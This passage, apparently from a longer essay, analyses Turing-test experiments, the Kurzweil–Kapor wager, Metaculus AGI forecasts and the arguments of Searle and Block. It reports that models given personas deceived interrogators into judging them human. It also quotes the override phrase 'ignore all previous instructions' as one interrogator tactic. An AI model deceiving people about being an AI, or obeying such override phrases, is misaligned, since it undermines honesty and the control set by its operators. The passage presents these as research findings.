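An interrogator is right whenever the model loses, so the interrogators' true accuracy could be anywhere from 47%, which is no better than guessing, to 69%. With two fewer wins, the model would have failed. Jones and Bergen don't claim that the model robustly passed in this condition, because it clearly failed with the undergraduates.

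In the same data, GPT-4.5 without a persona didn't do significantly better than ELIZA, a program from 1966, in either group. Treating "no significant difference" as "indistinguishable" would therefore imply that Prolific workers couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a person or from ELIZA, even though they could tell ELIZA from a person.

Small tests make this problem worse. Suppose that interrogators can pick out a certain machine 60% of the time, so that its true win rate is 40%. The chance that it passes by this criterion depends heavily on how many games the organisers run:

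| Games played | Chance that the machine passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 87% |
| 76 | 49% |
| 300 | 3% |

A small test therefore gives an organiser the best chance of reporting a pass. Inattentive interrogators also make a pass more likely, because guessing pushes the rate at which each witness is judged human towards 50%.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check whether interrogators were just guessing. Interrogators picked it as the human only 23% of the time, so they can't all have been. But that is 27 percentage points below chance, and an experiment that detects a gap that large may still miss one of 8 points.

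A sounder method is to decide beforehand how big a difference matters and then require enough games to rule it out. For instance, the organisers could declare a pass only if the whole confidence interval lay above 45%. A machine that was indistinguishable from people would need about 780 games to have an 80% chance of meeting this standard.

GPT-4.5 with a persona had a win rate significantly above 50% in both groups, with intervals of roughly 60% to 78% for undergraduates and 69% to 82% for Prolific workers. Its result therefore doesn't depend on a null finding and isn't an artefact of a small sample. LLaMa's score with undergraduates is much less secure. It won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate as low as 36%.

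### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games that typically ran to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, using the same persona.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's rate was only marginally above chance after a correction for testing more than one model. LLaMa's 84 wins in 151 games give an interval of about 48% to 64%, so the interrogators' true accuracy against it was probably no better than 52%. This null result is far more informative than the one from 76 games.

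Among Prolific workers, extending the games from five minutes to 15 seems to have helped interrogators against ELIZA, whose win rate fell from 27% to 17%. It may also have helped a little against LLaMa, whose win rate was 65% in the five-minute games. In those shorter games, interrogators did better against LLaMa the longer they talked, but Jones and Bergen found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in the 15-minute games. They didn't run the longer test with undergraduates, who had been better judges than the Prolific workers and had held LLaMa to a 45% win rate in five-minute games.

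### What the interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk instead of asking about sonnets, chess and arithmetic, as Turing had imagined. In 61% of the five-minute games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In 19% they just asked whether the witness was human, to which a machine instructed to deceive can easily answer yes.

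Interrogators did worst when they asked popular questions about the weather or about human experiences such as being in love. Jones and Bergen point out that models are trained on a great deal of text about these subjects. Interrogators did best when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or when they tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override the model's prompt. Few people tried either approach, and those who did may have been better judges anyway, so the questions themselves may not explain their success.

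A jailbreak slightly resembles French's questions about invented words, which probe associations, but it exploits a weakness in how developers build language models. A person would find the jailbreak puzzling or funny, and a developer could remove the weakness without making the model more human or more intelligent.

When interrogators explained their choices, they most often cited the witness's writing style (27%), followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). A typing error could count in a witness's favour. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. Some people thought ELIZA was human because it was sarcastic or seemed too rude to be an AI, not because it seemed clever. They expected machines to be polite and helpful.

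### Judging finished answers

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a preprint revised in September 2025, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues mostly studied judges who, unlike the interrogators in all these games, couldn't ask questions. They gathered answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were captioning an image, word association, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the dominant colour of a picture, listing three things in it, and moving one's eyes over it. They then ran 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 simple AI judges. A judge typically saw one answer or transcript and decided whether it came from a human or a machine.

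The researchers summarise each task with a score they call imitation detectability:

½ × [P(judge says "human" given a human) + P(judge says "machine" given a machine)]

A score of 1 means judges are always right, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. In the conversation task, judges recognised humans 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time, which gives 0.57. Captions also scored 0.57 and word associations 0.53. As at the Loebner contests, judges were often wrong about people. They classified conversations between two humans as human only 64% of the time, compared with 67% for the chatbot Blenderbot when it talked to another program.

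Zhang and colleagues also ran a live three-party version on a phone app, in which a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5. The judges were right every time, even when they had only one exchange with each witness. This was partly because GPT-3.5's safety training led it to refuse sensitive questions by explaining that it was an AI program. The length and timing of its answers may also have helped the judges identify it. The researchers then repeated the test with LLaMa-3-70B, without its safeguards, in 188 further trials with 28 people. The judges now made mistakes, but fewer as the number of exchanges grew.

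The 72,191 tests are therefore weaker evidence about Turing's game than their number suggests. Most of the verdicts were on fixed answers, many from systems that were already old. A judge who can choose the next question has a considerable advantage, at least against a model trained to identify itself.

Developers score image captions by how closely they match captions that people have written. Zhang and colleagues found that systems with higher scores on these measures weren't reliably harder to tell from humans. For example, the model GIT scored higher than BLIP, but BLIP was harder to tell from humans.

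### Intelligence or humanlikeness

Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is best understood as a test of humanlikeness. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes the researchers as saying of the test, "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness." Jones and Bergen suggest that in 1950 lack of intelligence was the biggest obstacle to seeming human, so a test of humanlikeness was in effect a test of intelligence. Now that computers do well at mathematics and chess, nobody regards skill at these as a sign of being human.

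The persona results are the best evidence for this reading. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona and 36% without one, though its knowledge and reasoning skill were the same in both cases. If the score measured intelligence in any direct way, a paragraph about a shy young person who uses slang could hardly have doubled it. GPT-4o's score also supports this reading, since GPT-4o won no more often than ELIZA despite being far more capable at almost any mental task.

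Intelligence still plays some part in passing. ELIZA could not have played the persona, because following a character description through an unplanned conversation takes a good command of language. Jones and Bergen go further and argue that superficial tricks can't account for a pass. In a three-party game the machine competes with a real person, so to pass it has to seem more human than about half of its human opponents.

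That argument is weaker than it looks, because the difficulty of the test depends on the judge. If interrogators decide mainly by slang and typing errors, a machine can beat a real person by using more of both, much as Gunderson's rock-dropping box could compete with a human foot. The interrogators' explanations suggest that style mattered a lot. Jones and Bergen themselves say that a witness's score depends on how well it fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or clashes with their idea of an AI. Those ideas may change quickly as people get used to chatbots, so the same machine could pass one year and fail the next.

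Other researchers want to stop judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, Umang Bhatt and his co-authors argued in *Science* that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI, even though AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

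### The case for longer tests and better judges

Rahimov and colleagues, by contrast, want to make the test harder, with longer conversations, judges experienced in detecting language models, and human witnesses who are experts in their fields. In the most demanding version, both witnesses could use the internet and other AI systems, and the judge could ask for a working program or a video. They argue that a machine that remained indistinguishable from people under these conditions would have shown human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world. This is plausible because the judge would be checking real work. But it changes the test a good deal, and the requirement to sound human would add little to the evidence of intelligence.

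Rahimov and colleagues also criticize an earlier version of Jones and Bergen's study, which covered only the five-minute games. Interrogators exchanged few messages and earned no bonus for being right. Participants switched between asking and answering, which may have confused them, and nobody checked that they had understood the instructions. Interrogators correctly identified ELIZA only about three-quarters of the time, which Rahimov and colleagues regard as a sign of a faulty set-up. The 15-minute games partly address these complaints, since conversations were nearly three times as long and interrogators identified ELIZA 83% of the time, though they still received no bonus.

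Another of their objections is that a machine should never score above 50%, because nothing can be more human than a human. A higher score, they say, means something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed as witnesses, one might regularly beat the other. That explains how GPT-4.5 could score 73% without any error in the procedure, but the score doesn't make it indistinguishable from people. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have identified GPT-4.5 correctly 73% of the time, so something in the conversations separated it from the humans, and the interrogators misread it.

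The strongest reason to want experienced judges is that feedback might teach them to read correctly the signs that other judges misread. The evidence so far is mixed. Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were no better as judges. Zhang and colleagues tested 33 AI experts on finished answers and found them better than other people at recognising machines, but no better at recognising humans. Training judges with feedback improved their performance slightly, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. The training was brief and the judges couldn't ask questions, so the result doesn't show how well a practised interrogator could do.

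Rahimov and colleagues ran an experiment to show that the format matters. In the "simple" version, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the "enhanced" version, a participant took a short quiz on the rules, then chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. Both humans earned a bonus if the participant identified the machine, so they were working together.

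| Prompt given to the machine | Correct in the simple version | Correct in the enhanced version |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions to seem human | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Instructions to seem human | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

The enhanced version clearly produced better results, but the two versions differ in length, payment and the number of witnesses, so nobody can say which change helped. In the simple version the partner was always a machine, so a participant who distrusted everyone would have scored 100%. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny. It has about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as the LLaMa in Jones and Bergen's games, so its failure is weak evidence of how a stronger model would have done.

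Language models have done poorly in other three-party tests. Rahimov and colleagues cite an experiment by Temtsin, Proudfoot and others with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. In another experiment, by Restrepo Echavarría, interrogators identified GPT-4 in 9 of 10 conversations of about seven minutes. These models are older than GPT-4.5 and had different prompts, so the results neither contradict Jones and Bergen nor show how much of the difference was due to time. Jones and Bergen have tried games of up to fifteen minutes, far short of the two hours that some forecasters require, and agree that much longer games and expert interrogators are the obvious next step.

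### The Turing Hotel

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment with 17 people and 19 AI agents. The software put them in groups of four under false names and let them talk about anything for three minutes. Each participant, human or AI, then had to say which of the others were human. Nobody knew beforehand how many humans were in their group.

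The human guests answered correctly 72% of the time. Di Maio and colleagues say that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. With three other guests there are eight possible answers, so 72% looks excellent next to the 12.5% expected from random guessing.

But Di Maio and colleagues also report two figures that make the 72% accuracy look less good. Half of the guests whom people labelled human were human, and people identified about 66% of the humans. If they scored each guest separately, these figures fit an accuracy of 72% only if about 28% of the guests were human. Someone who labelled every guest a machine would then also have been right 72% of the time. People may still have found real clues, since labelling everyone a machine would have identified none of the humans, but the accuracy figure alone can't show whether they did.

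The machines were small, freely available models. Humans wrote about five words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many and sent messages far more often. Humans made about twice as many spelling mistakes. These differences have nothing to do with how well a system reasons, and builders could remove them with better prompts.

The AI agents judged less accurately than the people, at 47%, and too often took other machines for humans. Inc. Russia describes a similar result from Université Paris Cité, where researchers used seven chatbots as interrogators, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let each ask up to ten questions. In 98 conversations with machines, the interrogators caught only three, all of which had received only a short instruction to act human. On average, they judged other chatbots human more often than they did real people. None caught a machine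 playing a detailed character, a 21-year-old runner who liked the jazz trumpet and could make typing errors.

Programs trained specifically for detection do better. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, which learn from labelled examples, to tell human answers from machine ones. On image captions, the classifiers recognised 72% of human answers and 83% of machine answers, compared with 67% and 46% for human judges. But when the caption classifier had only as much practice as the people who received feedback, it did worse than they did. On a system they had not seen in training, the classifiers for captions and word associations still beat human judges, but the one for conversation did slightly worse.

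## The Kurzweil–Kapor wager and the Metaculus questions

In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their wager needs a clear verdict, whereas researchers who run a Turing test can report an ambiguous result. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets out their terms and reasons. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if he wins.

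### The rules

A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on it or name a deputy, and these two members choose a third to represent the middle ground. The committee picks three judges and three "human foils", the wager's term for human witnesses. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text message for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. All four candidates may invent a life story.

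Each judge then says of every candidate whether it is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the machine must meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Its median rank equals or exceeds the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

A judge may call all four candidates human, or all four machines, but the ranking requires a comparison, as Turing's three-party game did. The ranking condition is also demanding. If the judges found the machine so humanlike that they could only rank the four candidates at random, it would come in the top two half the time without ties. Ties count in its favour and raise its chance to 9 in 16, or 56%, so a perfect imitation of a person would fail at least 44% of the time.

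The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, not even an external computer. This keeps the standard as it was in 2001, but it rules out the test that Rahimov and colleagues want, in which the human witnesses can also use AI.

The committee has much left to decide, including the judges' instructions. The rules do not require the judges to know about AI or to ask hard questions. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) also allows Kurzweil and Kapor to change rules that prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent, which Kurzweil takes to be detecting human-level intelligence in a machine. Scholars still disagree about what Turing intended, so applying that last ground could cause a dispute.

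### How much three judges can show

Suppose the machine has the same probability p of convincing each judge that it is human, and that the judges decide independently. It can convince exactly two of them in three ways, each with probability p²(1−p), and all three with probability p³. Its chance of meeting the first condition is therefore:

3p²(1−p) + p³

A machine that convinces 20% of judges would meet the condition 10% of the time, and one that convinces 50% of judges would meet it half the time.

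The wager requires at least three trials in each session but doesn't specify how many the machine must pass. The committee's choice could matter more than a considerable improvement in the machine:

| Chance of convincing each judge | Two or more judges, in one trial | In at least one of three trials | In at least two of three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 28% | 3% |
| 30% | 22% | 52% | 12% |
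| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 99% | 88% |

These figures would all be lower if they included the ranking condition. They also assume that the trials are independent, which is more plausible if the committee brings in new judges every time. Judges may also share blind spots. If all three always agreed, a panel would be no more informative than one judge, and the machine in the top row would meet the first condition in 20% of trials instead of 10%.

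One trial gives a likelihood ratio of about 5 between a machine that convinces half of all judges and one that convinces a fifth. That is useful evidence, but much weaker than a reader might expect from 24 hours of questioning. Long interviews give each judge more to go on, but they don't make up for the small number of judges. A panel of 31 that decided by majority would almost never pass the weaker machine, but it would still pass the stronger one only half the time, because that machine's rate of convincing judges is exactly at the threshold for a majority.

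### Why each man expected to win

Kapor argued that humans, who have bodies, senses and feelings, learn mainly from experience, with book learning added on top. In his view, people can't put most of what they know about physical and emotional life into words, so a machine won't learn it from books, however many it scans. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but not fooling a smart judge who was determined to expose it by asking about being human. He also pointed to the field's record of over-optimism, including the boom and bust in expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) in the 1980s.

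Kurzweil agreed that responding to emotion was the hardest part of the test, and thought this made it a good test. Conversation can jump quickly between any two parts of human knowledge, so he believed no set of tricks could pass a properly designed test without fully human-level intelligence. He estimated the brain's processing rate at 20 million billion operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that rate before 2020. He also expected scientists to work out how the brain functions, region by region, and copy its methods in software. The resulting machine would then educate itself by reading.

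Neither argument has held up well. The language models that now do well in short Turing tests learnt from text, without a detailed copy of the brain. Kurzweil was right that machines would learn by reading, but he expected this to be the last step, after reverse engineering the brain had made it possible.

Kapor had said that a machine could not learn enough from reading to pass as human, and the evidence so far is against him. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators did worst when they asked about things like being in love, which is close to the questioning he thought would expose a machine. He can still answer that those interrogators were mostly making small talk. A judge in his wager would have two hours, and could return to an earlier story and ask for details that someone who had lived through it would know.

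### Where the bet stands

Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, after Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test. In a statement reprinted by Integral Options (2014), he wrote of an "era of premature announcements", but maintained that the test was the right measure of human-level intelligence if it had the right rules. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that Turing had not made clear how to run the test, and that 15 minutes was not enough.

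By that standard, even the longer of Jones and Bergen's two experiments falls short. It also had no committee, and its interrogators questioned two witnesses instead of four. Neither Kurzweil nor Kapor appears to have claimed or conceded the wager because of it. In May 2026 La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil still expected a machine to pass in 2029 and thought that date might be conservative. It did not mention the bet. Kapor wrote in 2002 that he looked forward to comparing notes in 2029, and a machine has until the end of that year to pass.

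Wink, in notes on Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, records the argument that AI now has to "play dumb" to pass as human, because it writes too fast and knows too much to be any one person. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold, argued that no developer would train a model to lie well enough, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a two-hour test but less so for one lasting a few minutes, since Jones told UC San Diego that it was "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans".

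Forecasters thought Kurzweil was likely to win, though their estimates depended on the question. On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, Barnett (2020) asked whether an AI would pass the wager's test before 2030. The forecast was 85% in October 2025. A few months earlier, traders in Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave a 60% chance that the Long Now Foundation would declare him the winner. The gap may partly reflect doubt about whether the organisers will run the test and agree on a result, but the two sites also have different users.

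Another Metaculus question concerns a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. It lasts at least two hours, and the judges and human witnesses all understand AI well and do their best to expose the machine. In October 2025 the median forecast for a pass was 10 May 2029, which puts the chance of one before 2030 only a little above 50%. Forecasters who gave 85% to the wager presumably thought its test was easier, which would make sense because the machine has to fool only two of three judges, the judges don't have to be experts, and the wager allows more than one attempt.

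### The "weakly general AI" question

Conversation is only one of four requirements in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). According to Metaculus, the question was a response to expert surveys that disagreed widely about when general AI would arrive. It counts a system only if it can meet all of the following conditions, each of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

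- It reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a demanding set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection.
- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

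The last three test abilities that a system good at conversation could avoid having to show. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Working out what is too big takes some common sense about objects, and a program can't avoid the question with a vague reply or a change of subject. The mathematics section has definite right answers, and the limit on past papers is meant to stop developers from drilling a system on the exam. *Montezuma's Revenge* tests whether a system can learn something new by exploring, in a game that rewards the player so rarely that random attempts make almost no progress.

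The system must also be "unified". It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. Without this requirement, a developer could combine a chatbot, a calculator and a game-playing program in one interface and present them as a single system.

Several of these conditions no longer work well as tests. No program ever won the Loebner silver medal, and the contest had already stopped when the question opened in January 2020. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so the limit on them may exclude systems that would do well on a new exam. Developers also have little commercial reason to train a chatbot to play a 1984 video game. A system could therefore have all the abilities the question was meant to detect for some time before anyone showed that it met the conditions.

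### The "first general AI" question

Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, raises the standard from what a typical graduate finds easy to what "at least some humans" can do. The Turing test now lasts two hours, and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to unmask the machine. These instructions remove the easiest way to pass a short test, which is to get a judge who only wants to chat.

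Three further conditions cover physical skill, breadth of knowledge and programming:

- Given suitable robotic hardware and ordinary written instructions, the system assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
- It averages at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and scores at least 75% in every one of them.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS at the first attempt.

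The model car task tests physical abilities that Turing deliberately excluded. To assemble the car, a system has to recognise small parts, handle them without breaking them and notice when a step has gone wrong. Because there is a minimum score for every MMLU subject, a system can't make up for a low score in law with a high one in physics. The programming problems require code that runs, so judges don't have to decide how intelligent an answer sounds. As in the easier question, one unified system has to do everything.

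### Why the dates have moved

The median forecast for weakly general AI moved earlier during 2025 and has since moved later:

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time still to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 32 months |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
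| November 2025 | November 2027 | about 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

In the 11 months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later. A shift like this can happen even if no forecaster has come to expect slower progress.

In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it falls before 26 July 2026, when the question was still open. For a forecaster who had learnt nothing else, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast had reached 68% (the expired 36% plus half of the remaining 64%), around the middle of 2029.

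The actual median in July 2026 was almost a year earlier than that, so the drift doesn't show that forecasters expected slower progress. They may even have become more optimistic about the years still to come. The calculation is rough because some participants never update their forecasts and others joined along the way. The number of participants rose from 1,523 in Metaculus's February 2025 figures to about 1,800 in July 2026.

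The median forecast for the harder question has hardly changed. It was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in a page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, and October 2032 by July 2026. If forecasters had decided that AI in general was slowing down, this date should have slipped too. They may have been reacting to something specific to the easier question, such as a defunct prize or an old video game. A simpler explanation would also fit. The easier question's date may have slipped because time was passing without its conditions being met, which would affect the harder question less because forecasters had given it a much lower probability of being met by 2026.

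Forecasters' stated reasons give little help in choosing between these explanations. Metaculus lets users list the "key factors" behind a forecast and vote on them. In October 2025, the two with the most votes on the weakly general AI page were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna.

Separate forecasts for each condition would be more informative. The question about the long adversarial Turing test already isolates one condition, and in late 2025 its median forecast was about three years earlier than the median for the first general AI. Forecasters apparently expected a machine to convince a panel of experts that it was human well before the same machine could also assemble the model Ferrari.

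## Searle's room and Block's lookup table

A machine might convince a panel of experts, after hours of hard questions, that it was human. In the early 1980s the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block each imagined a machine that could succeed in such a conversation. Searle argued that its success would not show that it understood anything, and his argument applies to every computer program. Block used a single, very simple program to argue that such success would not show intelligence.

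### The man in the room

Searle argued against "strong AI", his name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. People who hear this infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could make similar inferences, and supporters of strong AI said that it understood the stories.

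Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, asks what it would be like to run such a program himself. He imagines that he is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which to hand back. Without his knowledge, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program, and the symbols he returns answers. Eventually, nobody reading his answers can tell them from a native speaker's.

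His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. According to strong AI, anything that runs the right program understands Chinese.
2. Searle runs the program, because he does by hand everything that a computer would do.
3. Searle understands no Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding, and a computer that only runs the program doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle denies only that a program could be enough by itself for thought. He believes that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that an artificial nervous system or a Martian with a different chemistry might think too. A program handles symbols by their shape, whereas thoughts have intentionality, which means that they are about something. Searle believes that brains produce intentionality through their biology and that anything else would need equivalent causal powers.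 The story of the room doesn't establish this claim. He also doesn't say what those powers are, so his theory gives no way to check whether a new machine has them.

### Systems, robots and simulated brains

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of what runs the program, and the whole system of man, rulebook, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

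His opponents can respond that he now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it passes the Turing test, and the value of that test is the point in dispute. This is a fair complaint, but Searle also assumes, as his opponents do not, that only what he says in English counts as evidence of whether he understands Chinese. If someone asked him in English whether he understood Chinese, he would say no, but if they asked in Chinese, the rules would have him answer yes, as a native speaker would.

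In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle thinks that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the limbs. He doesn't know this, and he still learns no Chinese.

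The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies the sequence of nerve firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man carrying out this program by opening and shutting valves in a network of water pipes, where each connection corresponds to a synapse. The system gives the right answers, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not their power to produce thoughts, and he compares it to a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. The comparison is persuasive only if understanding is like rain in that simulating it doesn't produce it. A simulated calculator does produce correct sums, and anyone who thinks understanding is more like calculation will expect a simulated brain to understand.

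All three replies concern what produces the room's answers. The answers were perfect from the start, so further conversation with the room could not settle who is right.

### A stored reply for every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block accepts that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, but he wants to show that behaving intelligently is not the same as being intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. He first strengthens the behavioural view by removing the human judge from its definition of intelligence, since mindless programs can fool judges and judges may reject an intelligent machine because of its odd style. The revised definition is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, which people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have.

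He then describes a machine that has the capacity but no intelligence. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which at least one side makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one at random and types its fourth line. It does nothing else for the hour. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that credit for a clever pun belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

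The list would be enormous. With an alphabet of 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30 × 30 strings of two characters and 30^500, or about 10^738, strings of 500 characters. Five hundred characters is only about 100 words, or half a minute of speech. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, estimates that the universe can hold no more than about 10^120 bits of information.

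Most of those strings are gibberish. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so each extra character about doubles the number of plausible passages instead of multiplying it by 30. That leaves around 2^500, or 10^150, passages of 500 characters, which is still far too many to store. Limiting the vocabulary doesn't help enough either. Block suggests restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, but *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay that discusses giant lookup tables, calculates that conversations of twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. Block's own rough estimate for an hour of ordinary English is 10^1500. He admits that ways of saving memory only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

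### Why an impossible machine still counts

Block thinks his argument works even though nobody could build the machine. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly is a definition, and a definition has to hold in every case we can coherently describe, including physically impossible ones. One imaginary machine that has the capacity but no intelligence is therefore enough to refute it.

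Critics might object that Block has simply invented a new meaning for "intelligent", and he answers with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move, plays it against the second, and then plays the second's reply against the first. Anyone who thought Jones was a genius would change their mind on learning his method. Our ordinary idea of intelligence already depends partly on how someone gets a result.

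The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to consider an amended definition, in which an intelligent system must also avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that anyone who accepts this amendment concedes his point, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine.

Another dispute concerns who fills in the table. McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that the table must be exhaustive and that its entries can't come from sentient beings acting out the replies. His conditions rule out the easiest explanation of why the machine seems unintelligent, which is that the intelligence in its replies is its authors'. But Block had already said that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because it would still only be searching a list.

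### Shieber's interactive proof

Shieber agrees with Block that a lookup table could pass in principle, and that passing therefore doesn't logically prove intelligence. He asks how likely a memorising machine is to pass a real test. To answer, he uses the interactive proof from computer science, in which a checker tests a claim by setting random challenges.

For example, a prover claims that two huge networks have different structures, and the checker lacks the computing power to check this directly. The checker secretly picks one network, scrambles its layout and asks the prover which it was. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right each round and less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Twenty correct answers therefore leave the checker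 with very little doubt that the structures differ, though they aren't a deductive proof.

Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test, not as a formal proof. His reasoning has four steps.

He starts by arguing from a sample to a general capacity. Imagine throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 land in the red, then red almost certainly covers more than half of the board. In the same way, a machine that responds sensibly in three-quarters of randomly chosen conversations can almost certainly do so in at least half of all conversations of that length, including those nobody tried. The chance that a machine below the 50% mark scores above 75% in k conversations is less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. (For 300 conversations Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula gives only about 1 in 140 million.)

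He next considers how much a memorising machine would have to store. If its builders knew which 100 conversations the judges would choose, 100 stored scripts would be enough. Because the judges choose at random, the machine needs scripts for about half of all the conversations they could choose, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

He then estimates how much information the universe can hold, raising the figure from 10^120 bits to 10^200 (about 2^664) to be safe. At one bit per character, a table of that size could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

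He concludes that a machine that keeps passing tests of a minute or more must be generating its replies from something far smaller than a list of conversations, rather than looking them up.

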